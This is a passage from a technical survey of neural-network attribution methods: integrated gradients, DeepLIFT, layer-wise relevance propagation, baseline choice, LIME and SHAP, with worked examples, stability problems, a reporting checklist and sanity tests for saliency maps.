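Completeness lets a user add up attributions over a region or a group of features and get a meaningful total. In a network that predicts whether a molecule is active against a protein, Sundararajan and colleagues found that bonded pairs of atoms contributed 46% of one score and unbonded pairs −3%. For integrated gradients, completeness also guarantees sensitivity (a), because when only one feature differs from the baseline, the others get 0 and that feature gets the whole difference in output.

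The attributions also do not depend on the units of measurement, a useful property that *A Rigorous Study of Integrated Gradients Method* (2022) lists among the axioms. If a clinic switches its blood sugar readings from mg/dL to mmol/L and adjusts the network to match, the slope for blood sugar becomes 18 times as large, but the distance from the baseline shrinks by the same factor, so the integrated gradient stays the same.

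These axioms leave a choice of path. On the film with two findings, one could raise x1 from 0 to 1 first, then x2. The score would reach 1 before x2 moved, so x1 would get an attribution of 1 and x2 would get 0. Raising x2 first would reverse the result. Both paths satisfy every axiom in the table, but they give two interchangeable findings different attributions. Sundararajan and colleagues therefore add a symmetry requirement, that features with interchangeable roles and equal values get equal attributions. They prove that the straight line is the only single path that always meets this requirement.

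The proof does not rule out other methods. Averaging the two orders also gives each finding 0.5, and Shapley values, on which SHAP is based, average over all orders. Sundararajan and colleagues acknowledge that such averages satisfy the axioms too. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) notes that later proofs reach integrated gradients from other axioms, which strengthens the case for it, but that each proof fixes the class of methods and the path in advance. The axioms also do not determine which baseline to use.

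### DeepLIFT

DeepLIFT reaches a similar division without the many steps. It runs the network once on the baseline, which Shrikumar and colleagues call the reference, and once on the input. For every unit in the network it notes the difference Δ between the two values. It then works backwards from the score with multipliers in place of slopes. The multiplier from x to a later unit t is the contribution C of x to the change in t, divided by the change in x:

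m(x→t) = C(x→t) / Δx

A slope describes a tiny change, whereas a multiplier describes the whole change from the reference to the input. Multipliers combine from layer to layer as slopes do, by multiplying along each route and adding up the routes:

m(x→z) = Σj m(x→yj) · m(yj→z)

For a weighted sum, each input's multiplier is its weight. For a function with one input, such as a ReLU, the Rescale rule sets the multiplier to Δoutput/Δinput. If Δinput is close to 0, this division becomes unstable, so DeepLIFT uses the gradient instead.

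In the two-finding network, the ReLU's input and output are both 1 at the reference. On the film with both findings, its input is −1 and its output is 0. The input has changed by −2 and the output by −1, so the ReLU's multiplier is 0.5, although its slope on this film is 0. The weights before and after the ReLU are both −1, so the multiplier from each finding to the score is (−1) × 0.5 × (−1) = 0.5. Each finding changed by 1, so DeepLIFT attributes 0.5 to each, as integrated gradients does.

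DeepLIFT's multipliers also remove sudden jumps in the attributions. Suppose part of a fraud score is ReLU(x − 10), where x is a payment in dollars. Gradient × input, a common shortcut, multiplies the gradient for each feature by the feature's value. It attributes 0 to a payment of $9.99. For a payment of $10.01, it attributes 10.01 to the payment and −10 to the constant, although the output is 0.01. With a reference of 0, DeepLIFT and integrated gradients both attribute 0.01 to the $10.01 payment.

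Shrikumar and colleagues recommend explaining the score before it is converted to a probability. For example, the sum of two features might be converted to a probability, with a reference of 0 for both. The probability is 0.5 at the reference and cannot rise above 1, so the attributions cannot add up to more than 0.5. If the features are 50 and 0, the first gets an attribution of 0.5. If both are 100, the first gets only 0.25, although its value has doubled.

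### When one feature limits another

Rescale can hide a feature that the score depends on. Shrikumar and colleagues illustrate this with a network that returns the smaller of two inputs, min(i1, i2), by computing i1 − ReLU(i1 − i2). Such a network could, for example, give a high score only when two findings are both pronounced. If i1 = 3 and i2 = 1, with a reference of 0 for both, the score is 1.

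The ReLU receives 2 and returns 2, so its multiplier is 1. Rescale divides this output into contributions of 3 from i1 and −1 from i2. The network then subtracts the ReLU's output from i1, so the final contributions are 3 − 3 = 0 for i1 and 0 − (−1) = 1 for i2. The larger finding gets no credit, although the score would be 0 without it.

The RevealCancel rule handles the positive and negative parts of the ReLU's input separately. Here the positive part is +3, from i1, and the negative part is −1, from i2. The rule asks how much each part changes the ReLU's output when it comes first and when it comes second, and takes the average:

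- The positive part changes the output from 0 to 3 if it comes first. If it comes second, the ReLU's input rises from −1 to 2 and the output from 0 to 2. The average is 2.5.
- The negative part changes nothing if it comes first, because the output is already 0. If it comes second, the output falls from 3 to 2. The average is −0.5.

After the subtraction, i1's contribution is 3 − 2.5 = 0.5, and i2's is also 0.5. On the film with two findings, RevealCancel gives the same result as Rescale because both findings push the ReLU's input in the same direction.

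Integrated gradients also assigns all of the attribution to the smaller input in this example. Sundararajan and colleagues discuss the same function and regard the choice between the two answers as somewhat subjective. That seems fair, because both sets of attributions satisfy completeness. But a radiologist checking the evidence would probably want to see both findings, since removing either one would reduce the score to 0.

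Shrikumar and colleagues tested their rules on handwritten digits by erasing up to 157 pixels, or 20% of the image, whose removal should turn one digit into another, such as an 8 into a 3 or a 6. Over 1,000 images, erasing the pixels picked by RevealCancel changed the network's scores more than erasing those picked by the other methods, including Rescale. Integrated gradients did about as well as gradient × input, which suggests that saturation is uncommon in these simple images. But RevealCancel can assign importance to weak noise that a ReLU is meant to block, and in a test on DNA sequences, Shrikumar and colleagues got cleaner results by using Rescale in the convolutional layers.

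### One function, two sets of attributions

The main theoretical charge against DeepLIFT is that it violates implementation invariance. Sundararajan and colleagues give two networks as an example:

f(x1, x2) = ReLU(ReLU(x1) − 1 − ReLU(x2))

g(x1, x2) = ReLU(ReLU(x1 − 1) − ReLU(x2))

The two networks compute the same function, because the expressions inside the outer ReLU are equal when x1 is at least 1, and both networks return 0 when x1 is below 1. Both return 1 at the input (3, 1) and 0 at the baseline (0, 0).

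In f, the outer ReLU's input goes from −1 to 1 while its output goes from 0 to 1, so Rescale gives it a multiplier of 0.5. x1 adds 3 to that input and x2 adds −1, so their attributions are 1.5 and −0.5. In g, the outer ReLU's input goes from 0 to 1, so the multiplier is 1. x1 adds only 2, because the network has already subtracted the 1, and the attributions are 2 and −1. Integrated gradients gives 1.5 and −0.5 for both networks, because it uses only the slopes of the overall function.

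Sundararajan and colleagues point out that training could produce either version by chance. How much the difference matters depends on the user. An auditor who compares two releases of a vendor's system might see the attributions change even though every score stayed the same. A radiologist who explains one film with one fixed network won't see such a change, but she can't know whether an attribution of 2 reflects the function or how the vendor happened to build the network.

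In return, DeepLIFT is fast because it needs only one backward pass, whereas integrated gradients needs one for each step. The difference matters most when there are many predictions to explain. Fan, Wu and colleagues (2026) estimated in *A Practical Guide Towards Interpreting Time-Series Deep Clinical Predictive Models* that LIME would take 64 hours to explain predictions of death for 137,778 hospital patients. Integrated gradients with 50 steps was 36% faster, which would mean about 41 hours.

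Fan and colleagues also compared how faithful the methods were, using three networks on each of three clinical tasks. They removed the features that each method ranked highest and those it ranked lowest, and measured the fall in the predicted probability. Integrated gradients did better than DeepLIFT in eight of the nine combinations, and better than a random ranking in all nine. DeepLIFT did worse than the random ranking in three, all of them networks with attention. A likely reason is that attention multiplies two computed values, whereas DeepLIFT's published rules cover only weighted sums and functions of one input. Fan and colleagues offer another explanation, that later parts of an attention network compensate for changes in earlier ones. Removal tests have their own problems, but these results make DeepLIFT a poor choice for networks with attention, even though it is fast.

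### Layer-wise relevance propagation

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) is older than both methods. Bach, Binder and colleagues (2015) proposed it in *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation* as a way to break an image classifier's output down into contributions from single pixels. LRP starts with the class score and passes it back through the layers as "relevance". *What is relevant in a text document?* describes the governing principle, conservation, which requires the relevance in every layer to add up to the score. The user does not have to choose a baseline.

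The basic rule divides a unit's relevance among its inputs in proportion to what each one added to the unit's weighted sum. If two inputs added 3 and 1 and the unit has a relevance of 2, they get 1.5 and 0.5. The rule becomes unstable when contributions nearly cancel. With contributions of 3 and −2.99 and a relevance of 1, the shares are 300 and −299. A common variant therefore adds a small number ε to the size of the sum before dividing, which loses some relevance. *Resolving challenges in deep learning-based analyses of histopathological images using explanation methods* used ε = 1 in the last layers of networks that classify tissue images. With that setting, the shares in the second example would be about 2.97 and −2.96, and they would add up to about 0.01 instead of 1.

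Wang and colleagues note that without ε, LRP's basic rule equals gradient × input, apart from a scaling factor. It therefore gives 0 to each finding on the film that shows both, where the ReLU returns 0 and the entire score comes from the network's constant of 1. Sundararajan and colleagues say that LRP avoids the saturation problem, but the basic rule does not avoid it here. Gradient × input also depends only on the function the network computes, so their criticism about implementation invariance must concern LRP's other rules.

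Bias terms account for much of the disagreement among these methods. In a ReLU network without biases, gradient × input, basic LRP, DeepLIFT's Rescale rule and integrated gradients all agree if the baseline is zero, because scaling down the whole input never switches a ReLU on or off. Practical networks usually have biases, so the methods give different results.

LRP is harder to apply to transformers. *XAI for Transformers* (2022) attributes unreliable explanations mainly to the attention layers and layer normalisation, which rescales each list of numbers. In *AttnLRP*, Achtibat, Hatefi and colleagues (2024) extended the rules to attention. Where attention multiplies an attention weight by a value, each factor gets half of the relevance. *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* (2025) explains that the rule for turning raw attention scores into weights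 does not conserve relevance, so the total relevance can differ from the output score.

The extended method takes about as much computation as one backward pass. Achtibat and colleagues found it more faithful than the alternatives in their own tests on three language models and on vision transformers. Later work has tried to avoid writing new rules for each architecture. *Always Keep Your Promises* (2025) applies LRP to the record of elementary operations that software already keeps for computing gradients.

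### Choosing the baseline

The choice of baseline usually matters more to users than the choice between integrated gradients and DeepLIFT. Suppose a user compares the film with both findings to a baseline of (1, 0), a film with only the first finding. Both films score 1, so there is no difference to divide between the findings. The first finding is the same in both films, so it gets 0. The second changes from 0 to 1, but the ReLU's input is negative all the way, so the slope is 0 and the second finding also gets 0. These zeros are correct, because adding the second finding to the first does not raise the score. But a radiologist who saw them without knowing the baseline would conclude that the network had ignored both findings.

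A black image is the usual baseline for photographs. Sundararajan and colleagues recommend a baseline with a score near zero and no signal of its own. The second condition matters because one can imperceptibly alter a photograph of a microscope until its score for "elephant" is zero. If that photograph were the baseline, the attributions would also reflect the alteration.

With a black baseline, a black pixel's attribution is 0 however steep the slope, because the factor xi − x′i is 0. *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* shows a killer whale whose black parts stay unmarked for this reason. On a chest X-ray, a collapsed lung leaves an area of air beside it, which appears dark. A network may well rely on that darkness, but a map with a black baseline would give the area little attribution. A white baseline would have the same problem with bright, dense tissue.

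Zero can be an even worse baseline for a table of patient data. In an example from the same article, a network has learned that very low blood sugar is dangerous. If the baseline is all zeros, a patient's blood sugar of 0 gets an attribution of 0, although that level would be fatal. If the baseline is a normal level, very low and very high readings can both get nonzero attributions, and a normal reading gets an attribution of 0.

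| Baseline | What the attributions compare the case with | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Black or all zeros | A blank input | Dark areas and low values get little or nothing |
| Blurred copy | The same image without fine detail | Smooth areas get little |
| Random noise, averaged over many draws | An image with no structure | Unlike any real image |
| Training examples, averaged over many draws | The typical case in the data | Slower, and depends on which cases the data contain |
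| Clinically normal case | A healthy patient | Depends on which normal case the user picks |

A blurred copy of the image may be a better baseline for photographs than for chest X-rays. The cloudy patch of a pneumonia is already fairly smooth, so much of it remains in the baseline after blurring.

When attributions are averaged over training examples used as baselines, completeness requires them to add up to the score minus the average score of the baselines (*Integrated Gradient Correlation*, 2024). Suppose the film with both findings is compared with films from a screening programme, 80% of which show neither finding. Those baselines give each finding 0.5, and the rest give 0, so each finding gets 0.4 on average. With the same network and film, but baselines from an emergency department where only 20% of films show neither finding, each would get 0.1. The method can also give too much credit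 to irrelevant background, according to *Local Path Integration for Attribution* (2023).

A clinically normal baseline often best matches the question a doctor would ask, and it is easy to define for laboratory values. *ISeeU* (2019), which used DeepLIFT to explain predictions of death in intensive care, notes that the baseline can come from domain knowledge or from each feature's average. A normal chest X-ray is harder to supply because it comes from another person, whose heart and ribs differ slightly in shape, and the attributions will reflect those differences as well as the disease.

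*Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* compared several baselines on 1,000 photographs that Inception V4 classified correctly. The test removed the highest-ranked pixels and recorded how fast the score fell. Training examples and uniform random noise did better than most other baselines. The blurred baseline did equally well when the test removed pixels by blurring them, which suggests that baselines score better partly because they resemble the method used to remove pixels. When the test instead removed a box around the centre of each map, all the baselines performed about the same and only slightly better than random maps. The article does not name a best baseline.

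Aksoy (2025), in *Systematic Evaluation of Attribution Methods*, compared versions of integrated gradients on 500 photographs of skin lesions, scoring each by its overlap with the lesion outline, averaged over many thresholds. Integrated gradients with an all-zero baseline scored 0.061, and a version whose path runs from a blurred image to the sharp one scored 0.098. The second version scored about three times as high on small lesions (0.096 against 0.031), but the gap almost disappeared on large ones. Because the second version changes the path as well as the baseline, the baseline may not explain the whole gap. Overlap with the lesion also measures plausibility more than faithfulness. Aksoy standardised the images first, and after standardisation a value of zero usually means an average colour, not black, so a record that says only "zero baseline" is ambiguous.

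Plain colours also cause problems in pathology. In *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) in Computational Pathology*, Innani, You and colleagues (2026) warn that covering part of a tissue slide with a solid colour creates something that isn't tissue and distorts the attribution. Their point is about occlusion, but it applies equally to a black baseline and to the darkened slides along the path. They warn too that gradient methods are sensitive to the stain and the scanner, and want users to check that an explanation stays stable when these change.

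Empty glass appears white under an ordinary microscope, so a white baseline represents the absence of tissue better than a black one. But pale tissue such as fat then receives little attribution. A baseline patch of normal tissue from the same scanner, with the same stain, avoids the artificial colour and keeps staining differences out of the comparison. The attributions then describe only how the slide differs from that patch, so the patch belongs in the record with the heat map.

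## LIME and SHAP

LIME and SHAP, like RISE, need only the network's output scores for altered copies of the input, whereas integrated gradients and DeepLIFT need access to its internals. LIME and SHAP can both work by fitting a surrogate model to those scores. They differ mainly in how much weight they give each altered copy.

### LIME step by step

*Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) introduced LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations). LIME has six steps when applied to an image or a text.

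1. Divide the input into parts that a person can recognise. In a text these are words. In an image they are superpixels, patches of similar neighbouring pixels.
2. Make altered copies by switching parts off at random, which means deleting words or painting over superpixels. Write each copy as a list z′ with 1 for every part left on and 0 for every part switched off.
3. Run the network on each copy and note the score.
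4. Give each copy a weight, larger for copies that are closer to the original.
5. Fit a weighted sum of the ones and zeros to the scores, using at most K parts.
6. Report the coefficients of those parts and how well the sum fits the scores.

In symbols, LIME looks for the simple model g that solves

argmin over g in G of L(f, g, πx) + Ω(g), with L = Σ πx(z) · (f(z) − g(z′))²

Here f is the network, z is an altered copy of the original input x, and G is the class of simple models. Ω(g) is a penalty for complexity, which Ribeiro and colleagues make infinite for any sum with more than K parts. The weight of each copy is πx(z) = exp(−D(x, z)²/σ²), where D measures the distance between x and z, and σ is the kernel width. When σ is small, only the closest copies have much influence on the fit.

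A loan application has no image regions to mask, so LIME generates artificial applicants instead. According to *Statistical stability indices for LIME* (Visani, Bagli and colleagues, 2020), it draws each field's value from a normal distribution, treats the fields as independent, and weights the artificial applicants by their distance from the real one. The coefficient for a field gives the change in the score when that field rises by one standard deviation.

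A weighted sum over superpixels cannot explain every kind of model behaviour. Ribeiro and colleagues give the example of a model that labels sepia-toned photographs "retro", which no list of present and absent superpixels can explain. They also warn that a network may be too nonlinear, even close to the input, for a weighted sum to approximate it well. They therefore suggest estimating how well the sum fits the network and showing that estimate to the user.

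### The two findings again

The film with two findings has only four on/off combinations, so LIME can use all of them instead of a random sample. The table compares a fit that weights the four equally with one that gives more weight to combinations closer to the original film.

| Findings (x1, x2) | Network's score | Fitted score, equal weights | Weight favouring close copies | Fitted score, those weights |
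|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | 1 | 1.25 | 1 | 1.07 |
| (1, 0) | 1 | 0.75 | 0.5 | 0.87 |
| (0, 1) | 1 | 0.75 | 0.5 | 0.87 |
| (0, 0) | 0 | 0.25 | 0.1 | 0.67 |

With equal weights, each finding gets a coefficient of 0.5. With the other weights, each gets 0.2. If the weight of (0, 0) shrank to 0, both coefficients would fall to 0, because the score is 1 in all the other combinations. Occlusion also gives 0 for both findings. The LIME coefficients differ only because the kernel changes, since the network and the film stay the same.

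The usual measure of fit is R², the share of the variation in the scores that the weighted sum reproduces. It is 0.67 with equal weights and 0.30 with the other weights, although the second fit gives 1.07 for the film itself, much closer to the network's score of 1 than the first fit's 1.25. The scores near the film hardly vary, so the second fit has little variation to reproduce. A low R² is therefore a reason to look further, but it doesn't prove that the explanation is bad. Users should see R² beside the fitted and actual scores for their own case.

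### SHAP and the Shapley value

Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, proposed SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations) to remove the arbitrary choice of weights. It borrows the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a joint payoff among players. Here the players are the features. If v(S) is the score when only the features in the set S are present, and there are M features, the attribution of feature i is

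φi = Σ over S without i of [ |S|! (M − |S| − 1)! / M! ] · [ v(S with i) − v(S) ]

The formula adds the features one at a time, computes how much the score changes when feature i is added, and averages that change over all possible orders. On the film with two findings, the finding added first gets the whole difference of 1 and the second gets 0, so each averages 0.5 over the two orders.

Lundberg and Lee show that when a score is attributed through a weighted sum of present and absent features, only Shapley values meet three conditions. The attributions must satisfy completeness, which they call local accuracy. Features missing from the input must get an attribution of 0. If a network changes so that a feature contributes at least as much as before in every combination of features, that feature's attribution must not fall. The usual LIME weights violate the first condition, the third, or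 both.

Kernel SHAP, their method for estimating these values, is LIME with different weights. A copy with k of the M features present gets the weight

(M − 1) / [ C(M, k) · k · (M − k) ]

where C(M, k) is the number of ways to choose k features out of M. For ten features, a copy with nine present and a copy with only one present both get 0.1, and a copy with five present gets about 0.0014. LIME's default formula for images would give the first two copies weights of 0.98 and 0.02. SHAP thus treats a nearly empty input as just as informative as a nearly complete one, and nothing about it is local in LIME's sense.

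SHAP gives infinite weight to the cases where all features are present or none are, so the fitted sum must match the network's output in both. For the two findings, the sum and the network's output are both 0 at (0, 0) and both 1 at (1, 1). The error occurs for films with one finding, where the sum is 0.5 and the network's output is 1. LIME with equal weights produces the same two coefficients but spreads the error over all four combinations.

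An example from Lundberg and Lee shows that the weights LIME gives its samples can change even the sign of a feature's contribution. A sickness score is 5 when a patient has either fever or cough, 2 when the patient has both, and 0 with neither. For a patient with both, the Shapley values are 1 and 1. LIME gives the same values if it weights the four combinations equally, but with the weights 1, 0.5, 0.5 and 0.1 it gives −1.4 to each symptom, since removing either one would raise the score from 2 to 5. The positive values explain why the score is 2 and not 0, while the negative ones reflect that the score tends to rise if a symptom clears up. Lundberg and Lee also asked 30 people to divide the score between the symptoms, and their answers were much closer to SHAP's than to those of the other methods. This is evidence that people find SHAP's division natural, but it does not show that SHAP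 is more faithful to the model.

The exact calculation needs the score for every combination of features. An application with 20 fields has more than a million combinations, so Kernel SHAP samples them, as LIME does. It can still be slow: Fan and colleagues estimated that explanations for the hospital patients would take 300 hours with Kernel SHAP, compared with 64 hours with LIME. In their removal tests, Kernel SHAP did better than a random ranking of the features in all nine pairings of network and task, while LIME did worse than random in three. They ran LIME with only 200 samples per patient, which may account for part of the difference.

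### What it means for a feature to be absent

A network cannot score an application with the income left out, so v(S) needs a definition. Lundberg and Lee define it as the average score over cases that share the known values. To simplify the calculation, they assume that the features are independent, so the software can fill in the missing values from any case in the data.

The two definitions differ when features are correlated. Suppose a network's score is 1 for high income and 0 for low income, and it ignores the postcode. Half the applicants in the data have high incomes and live in one postcode, and the rest have low incomes and live in another. The average score is 0.5, so for an applicant with a high income, SHAP divides the remaining 0.5 between income and postcode.

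If the software treats the fields as independent, income gets 0.5 and postcode gets 0. If it averages over real cases with the same known values, the postcode alone reveals the income, and each field gets 0.25. The second result would mislead an auditor who wants to know which fields the network uses. But the first requires running the network on high earners in the low earners' postcode, who do not exist in the data. This toy network handles them correctly, but a trained network's output for them could be arbitrary.

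Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Attribution in Directed Acyclic Graphs Using Edge Intervention*, object to both definitions. They argue that when one feature causes another, treating the two as independent leaves out the cause's influence through the other feature. Averaging over matching cases lets information flow against the causal direction, so the effect gets credit that belongs to its cause. Their version of SHAP follows a user-supplied diagram of which features cause which. That requirement is reasonable for someone who wants to know how a change in income would affect the score, including through other features. It seems unnecessary for someone who only wants to know what the network does with the numbers on the form, and the bank would have to defend the diagram as well as the network.

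### The husky and the wolf

The best-known demonstration of LIME comes from the paper that introduced it, in which Ribeiro and colleagues deliberately trained a bad classifier to tell wolves from huskies. They chose 20 training photographs in which every wolf stood in snow and no husky did. The classifier was simple and took its inputs from an early layer of Google's Inception network. On 60 further photographs, it predicted "wolf" whenever there was snow or a light background at the bottom, whatever the animal looked like.

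The subjects were 27 graduate students who had taken at least one graduate course in machine learning. They saw ten photographs with the classifier's answers. The classifier was right about eight and wrong about two, a wolf without snow and a husky in snow. The students said whether they trusted the classifier to work in the real world, why, and how they thought it told the animals apart. Then they saw the same photographs with LIME's explanations and answered again. Three judges read the replies and decided by majority whether each student had mentioned snow.

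| | Before the explanations | After the explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted the classifier | 10 of 27 | 3 of 27 |
| Named snow as a possible cue | 12 of 27 | 25 of 27 |

The change is large, but the experiment has no control group. Every student looked at the photographs twice, and some might have noticed the snow on a second look without any help. No student saw explanations of a good classifier, so the fall in trust could partly be a general reaction to seeing how such a system works. The conditions also favoured LIME, because there was one cue, it filled large areas of the picture, and the students already knew that classifiers can learn spurious cues. A radiologist looking for a small lettered marker has a harder task.

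A less famous test in the same paper, on text, is more convincing than the husky experiment in one respect, because it checked whether removing the kind of fault LIME revealed would improve the classifier on new material. The classifier sorted online posts into those about Christianity and those about atheism, and was right on 94% of held-out posts. LIME showed that it relied on words from the message headers, such as "Posting" and "Host". "Posting" occurred in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those were in the atheism class. On web pages about the two subjects, the classifier was right only 57.3% of the time. A version trained after people had removed many such words did worse on the original posts (88.6%) but better on the web pages (69.0%).

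### Two runs, two explanations

LIME draws its altered copies at random, so two runs on the same input can give different coefficients and even select different features. *S-LIME* (2021) shows this with repeated explanations of one prediction by a model made of 500 decision trees, and adds that the step that selects the K features can increase the instability by letting in irrelevant ones. In lending, one run could attribute an applicant's refusal to her income and another to her years at the same address.

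Garreau and Mardaoui (2021), in *What Does LIME Really See in Images?*, prove that the coefficients for an image settle as the number of copies grows. The number of copies that guarantees this rises with the seventh power of the number of superpixels, so doubling the superpixels multiplies it by 128. It also rises steeply as the kernel narrows. At the default width of 0.25, the factor for the kernel alone is about 6 × 10²⁷, while the default number of copies is 1,000. The guarantee is far too cautious to be a useful guide, so users have to find out by trial how many copies they need.

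LIME also has difficulty when an image is divided into many superpixels. The standard software switches each superpixel off with a probability of one half. With 100 superpixels, about 96% of the copies have between 40 and 60 switched off, and only about one in 60,000 has fewer than 30 off. A typical run therefore contains no copies close to the original for the kernel to weight heavily. *Using Stratified Sampling to Improve LIME Image Explanations* (2024) finds that this makes explanations more confused, and proposes drawing the copies so that rarely sampled cases are better represented. The original design in the LIME paper varied the number of parts left on more widely, which would have reduced the problem.

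A similar problem arises with tables that have many columns. In high dimensions, the distances from one case to all the others become nearly equal, so the kernel no longer separates near cases from far ones. When Visani and colleagues used LIME to explain a credit model with 100 variables, it gave almost all the variables about the same small importance.

To detect unstable explanations, Visani and colleagues run LIME several times on the same applicant and compute two indices. The first is the average share of selected fields that two runs have in common, so two runs that each select five fields and have four in common score 80%. The second compares the same field's coefficients across runs, allowing for their statistical error. Both are needed because runs can select the same fields but give them different coefficients.

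SHAP is usually more stable than LIME on tabular data, according to *Measuring Explainer Stability via Attribution Separability* (2026) and *Measuring the Fragility of Trust* (2026). But the second paper tested tree-based models of customer loss, credit and staff turnover, for which SHAP can compute exact Shapley values. With a deep network, Kernel SHAP has to sample, as LIME does, so its advantage may be smaller.

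### Superpixels and what replaces them

How an image is divided into superpixels determines what its explanation can contain. In *When Superpixels Fail on Documents*, Telnoff, Boros and colleagues (2026) explained a network that sorts scanned documents into types such as invoices and budgets. They compared two common superpixel algorithms, Quickshift and SLIC, with regions drawn around blocks of text and with a grid of 16 rectangles. In the table, consistency is the average rank correlation between repeated runs.

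| Regions | Consistency | R² |
|---|---|---|
| Quickshift superpixels | 0.432 | 0.389 |
| SLIC superpixels | 0.792 | 0.218 |
| Text blocks | 0.933 | 0.557 |
| 4 × 4 grid | 0.975 | 0.508 |

The grid was the most consistent between runs, although it ignores what is on the page. It has few regions, and fewer coefficients are easier to estimate. Consistency is therefore a poor guide to whether the regions suit the image. Even the fit with the best R² in the table leaves more than 40% of the variation in the scores unexplained.

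Many documents in this collection have printed identification codes that reveal their type, and earlier studies found that networks exploit these codes. Telnoff and colleagues checked 60 documents by hand. When the regions were text blocks, LIME ranked the code first in 15 documents. With SLIC superpixels, the code was among the top five regions in only 5 of those 15, and its average rank in the other 10 was about 39. SLIC had merged the small code with the paper around it. The comparison covers only documents where text blocks succeeded, so it does not show how often SLIC finds a code that text blocks miss. Still, merging is a plausible explanation for the lower ranks, and the same problem would apply to the hospital marker in the corner of an X-ray.

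LIME's coefficients also shrink when a cue is split among several superpixels. Garreau and Mardaoui calculate that, with a wide kernel, if a network detects a shape only when all of it is visible and the shape spans p superpixels, each superpixel gets a coefficient of about 1/2^(p−1). A nodule split among four superpixels would get 1/8 for each piece, for a total of 0.5, while the Shapley values would be 1/4 each and add up to 1. LIME's coefficients shrink even when only a sliver of the shape crosses into the next superpixel.

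LIME's explanation depends as much on the fill as on the outlines of the superpixels. By default, LIME replaces a superpixel with its own average colour, so switching off a patch of even brightness changes almost nothing, and the patch gets a coefficient near 0 however much the network depends on it. Superpixel algorithms tend to produce even patches, so LIME can miss the cloudy area of a pneumonia, as integrated gradients can with a blurred baseline. Black fill avoids this but causes the same problem in dark areas, as a black baseline does in integrated gradients. Garreau and Mardaoui explain the resemblance by showing that, for smooth networks, LIME's coefficients come close to the integrated gradients added up over each superpixel, with the fill as the baseline. The match is weaker in large networks. For Inception V3, the overlap between the two methods' top five superpixels, measured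 as the number shared divided by the number in either list, averaged 0.35, against 0.05 for a random choice.

### Proposed repairs

The simplest way to make LIME's explanations repeatable is to fix the random seed, the number that starts the software's random draws, so that every run produces the same altered copies of the input. *Explainability Fact Sheets* (2019) lists this among the ways to make LIME consistent. The explanation is no more accurate, because it is still one draw out of many, and running the software again will no longer reveal the instability.

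Other repairs change the sampling. *S-LIME* keeps adding copies until a statistical test indicates that the choice of features is stable. *BayLIME* (2020) combines the samples with prior knowledge, which helps most when each run of the network takes a lot of computation and the user can do only a few. Another proposal replaces the random samples with cases from the training data. *OptiLIME* (2020) notes that this gives stable results but can describe the model badly where there are few such cases.

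For images, researchers have changed how LIME divides the picture into regions and what it puts in place of the removed ones. *Effect of Superpixel Aggregation on Explanations in LIME* (2019) improved the match between explanations and relevant areas by 36.55% on 85 biological images by tuning only the settings of Quickshift, the algorithm that draws the regions. *LIMEcraft* (2021) found automatic regions unsafe for many medical images and lets the user draw them by hand. This suits a radiologist who wants to test a particular patch, but she is unlikely to draw a region around a cue she does not suspect. *Inpainting Insights* (2026) fills the gaps with realistic content, so that the network receives something closer to a normal photograph. This made the rankings of the top superpixels slightly less stable. Over ten runs on each of 100 images, agreement between rankings was 0.852 with this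 fill and 0.889 with ordinary LIME, on a scale from 0 to 1.

### A checklist for users

Even with these repairs, users still have to choose settings, which should be reported as they are for Grad-CAM or occlusion. Aksoy, for example, reports 1,000 copies per image, a kernel width of 1.0, the strength of the regression penalty and the random seed. The checks below require extra runs of the network, but most are needed only once for each type of case.

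| Setting | What to record | What to check |
|---|---|---|
| Samples | Number of altered copies | Double the number and see whether the top features stay the same |
| Kernel | Distance measure and width; for SHAP, that it used the Shapley weights | Halve and double LIME's width and look for coefficients that change sign |
| Segmentation | Algorithm, its settings and the number of regions | Make sure that small suspected cues, such as a marker, have their own region |
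| Fill value | Colour or method; for tables, the cases that supply the replacement values | Try a second fill, especially for even or dark areas |
| Repeat runs | Number of runs, each with a different seed | Report the range of each coefficient, not one run |
| Fit | R², and the fitted score beside the network's score for this case | Treat the coefficients with caution if the two scores are far apart |

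These checks can detect artifacts of sampling and settings, but not deception. Garreau and Mardaoui mention that LIME is vulnerable to deliberate attack, and developers can build a model that appears harmless when explained with such methods.

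## Testing whether an explanation reflects the network

An explanation can be unfaithful to the network even if it stays the same over repeated runs. Nobody knows what a correct heat map for a trained network would look like, so researchers test faithfulness indirectly. They scramble the network's weights and see whether the map changes, remove the features that the map highlights and see whether the score falls, or plant a cue in the training data so that they know what the map should highlight. A careful user would run the tests in roughly that order, because scrambling the weights needs no training, while planting a cue means training another network.

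### Scrambling weights or labels

A map that explains what a network has learned should change when the network loses that learning. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) built two tests on this idea in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*. For the weight test, they replaced a trained network's weights with random numbers, block by block from output to input, and redrew the map for the same image after each block. For the label test, they shuffled the labels of the training images and trained another network on the result. This network could only memorise, and it got more than 95% of the training images right but did no better than guessing on new ones. They argue that if a map for a CT scan stays the same when the network is trained on randomly assigned diagnoses, the map doesn't explain how scans relate to diagnoses.

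The tests used Inception v3 and small networks for handwritten digits and pictures of clothing. Gradient maps and Grad-CAM maps changed in both tests. Guided backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM maps barely changed in the weight test, however many blocks had random weights. In the label test, guided backpropagation maps did change, but they still marked most of the digit and would have looked plausible to an analyst.

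The maps that failed resemble the output of an edge detector, an image-processing tool that outlines objects without using a network. Adebayo and colleagues show how edges get into the gradient maps of a network with a single convolutional layer. The gradient at a pixel depends only on the filter's weights and on which of the surrounding ReLUs are on. Across an area of even brightness, the same ReLUs are on everywhere, so the gradient stays constant. It changes where the brightness changes, whether the filters are random or trained.

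A method's failure on this test is serious for a developer or an auditor, because a map that looks the same for a trained and an untrained network cannot show what the training did. Passing proves much less, because a program that used the weights to seed a random number generator and coloured the pixels from its output would pass easily.

### Measuring the change

For integrated gradients, the result of the weight test depends on how one compares the maps. When Adebayo and colleagues tested an image of a bird, the bird remained visible in the maps after they scrambled several blocks. But the rank correlation between the old and new attributions, with their plus and minus signs kept, fell to zero almost as soon as they scrambled the top layers.

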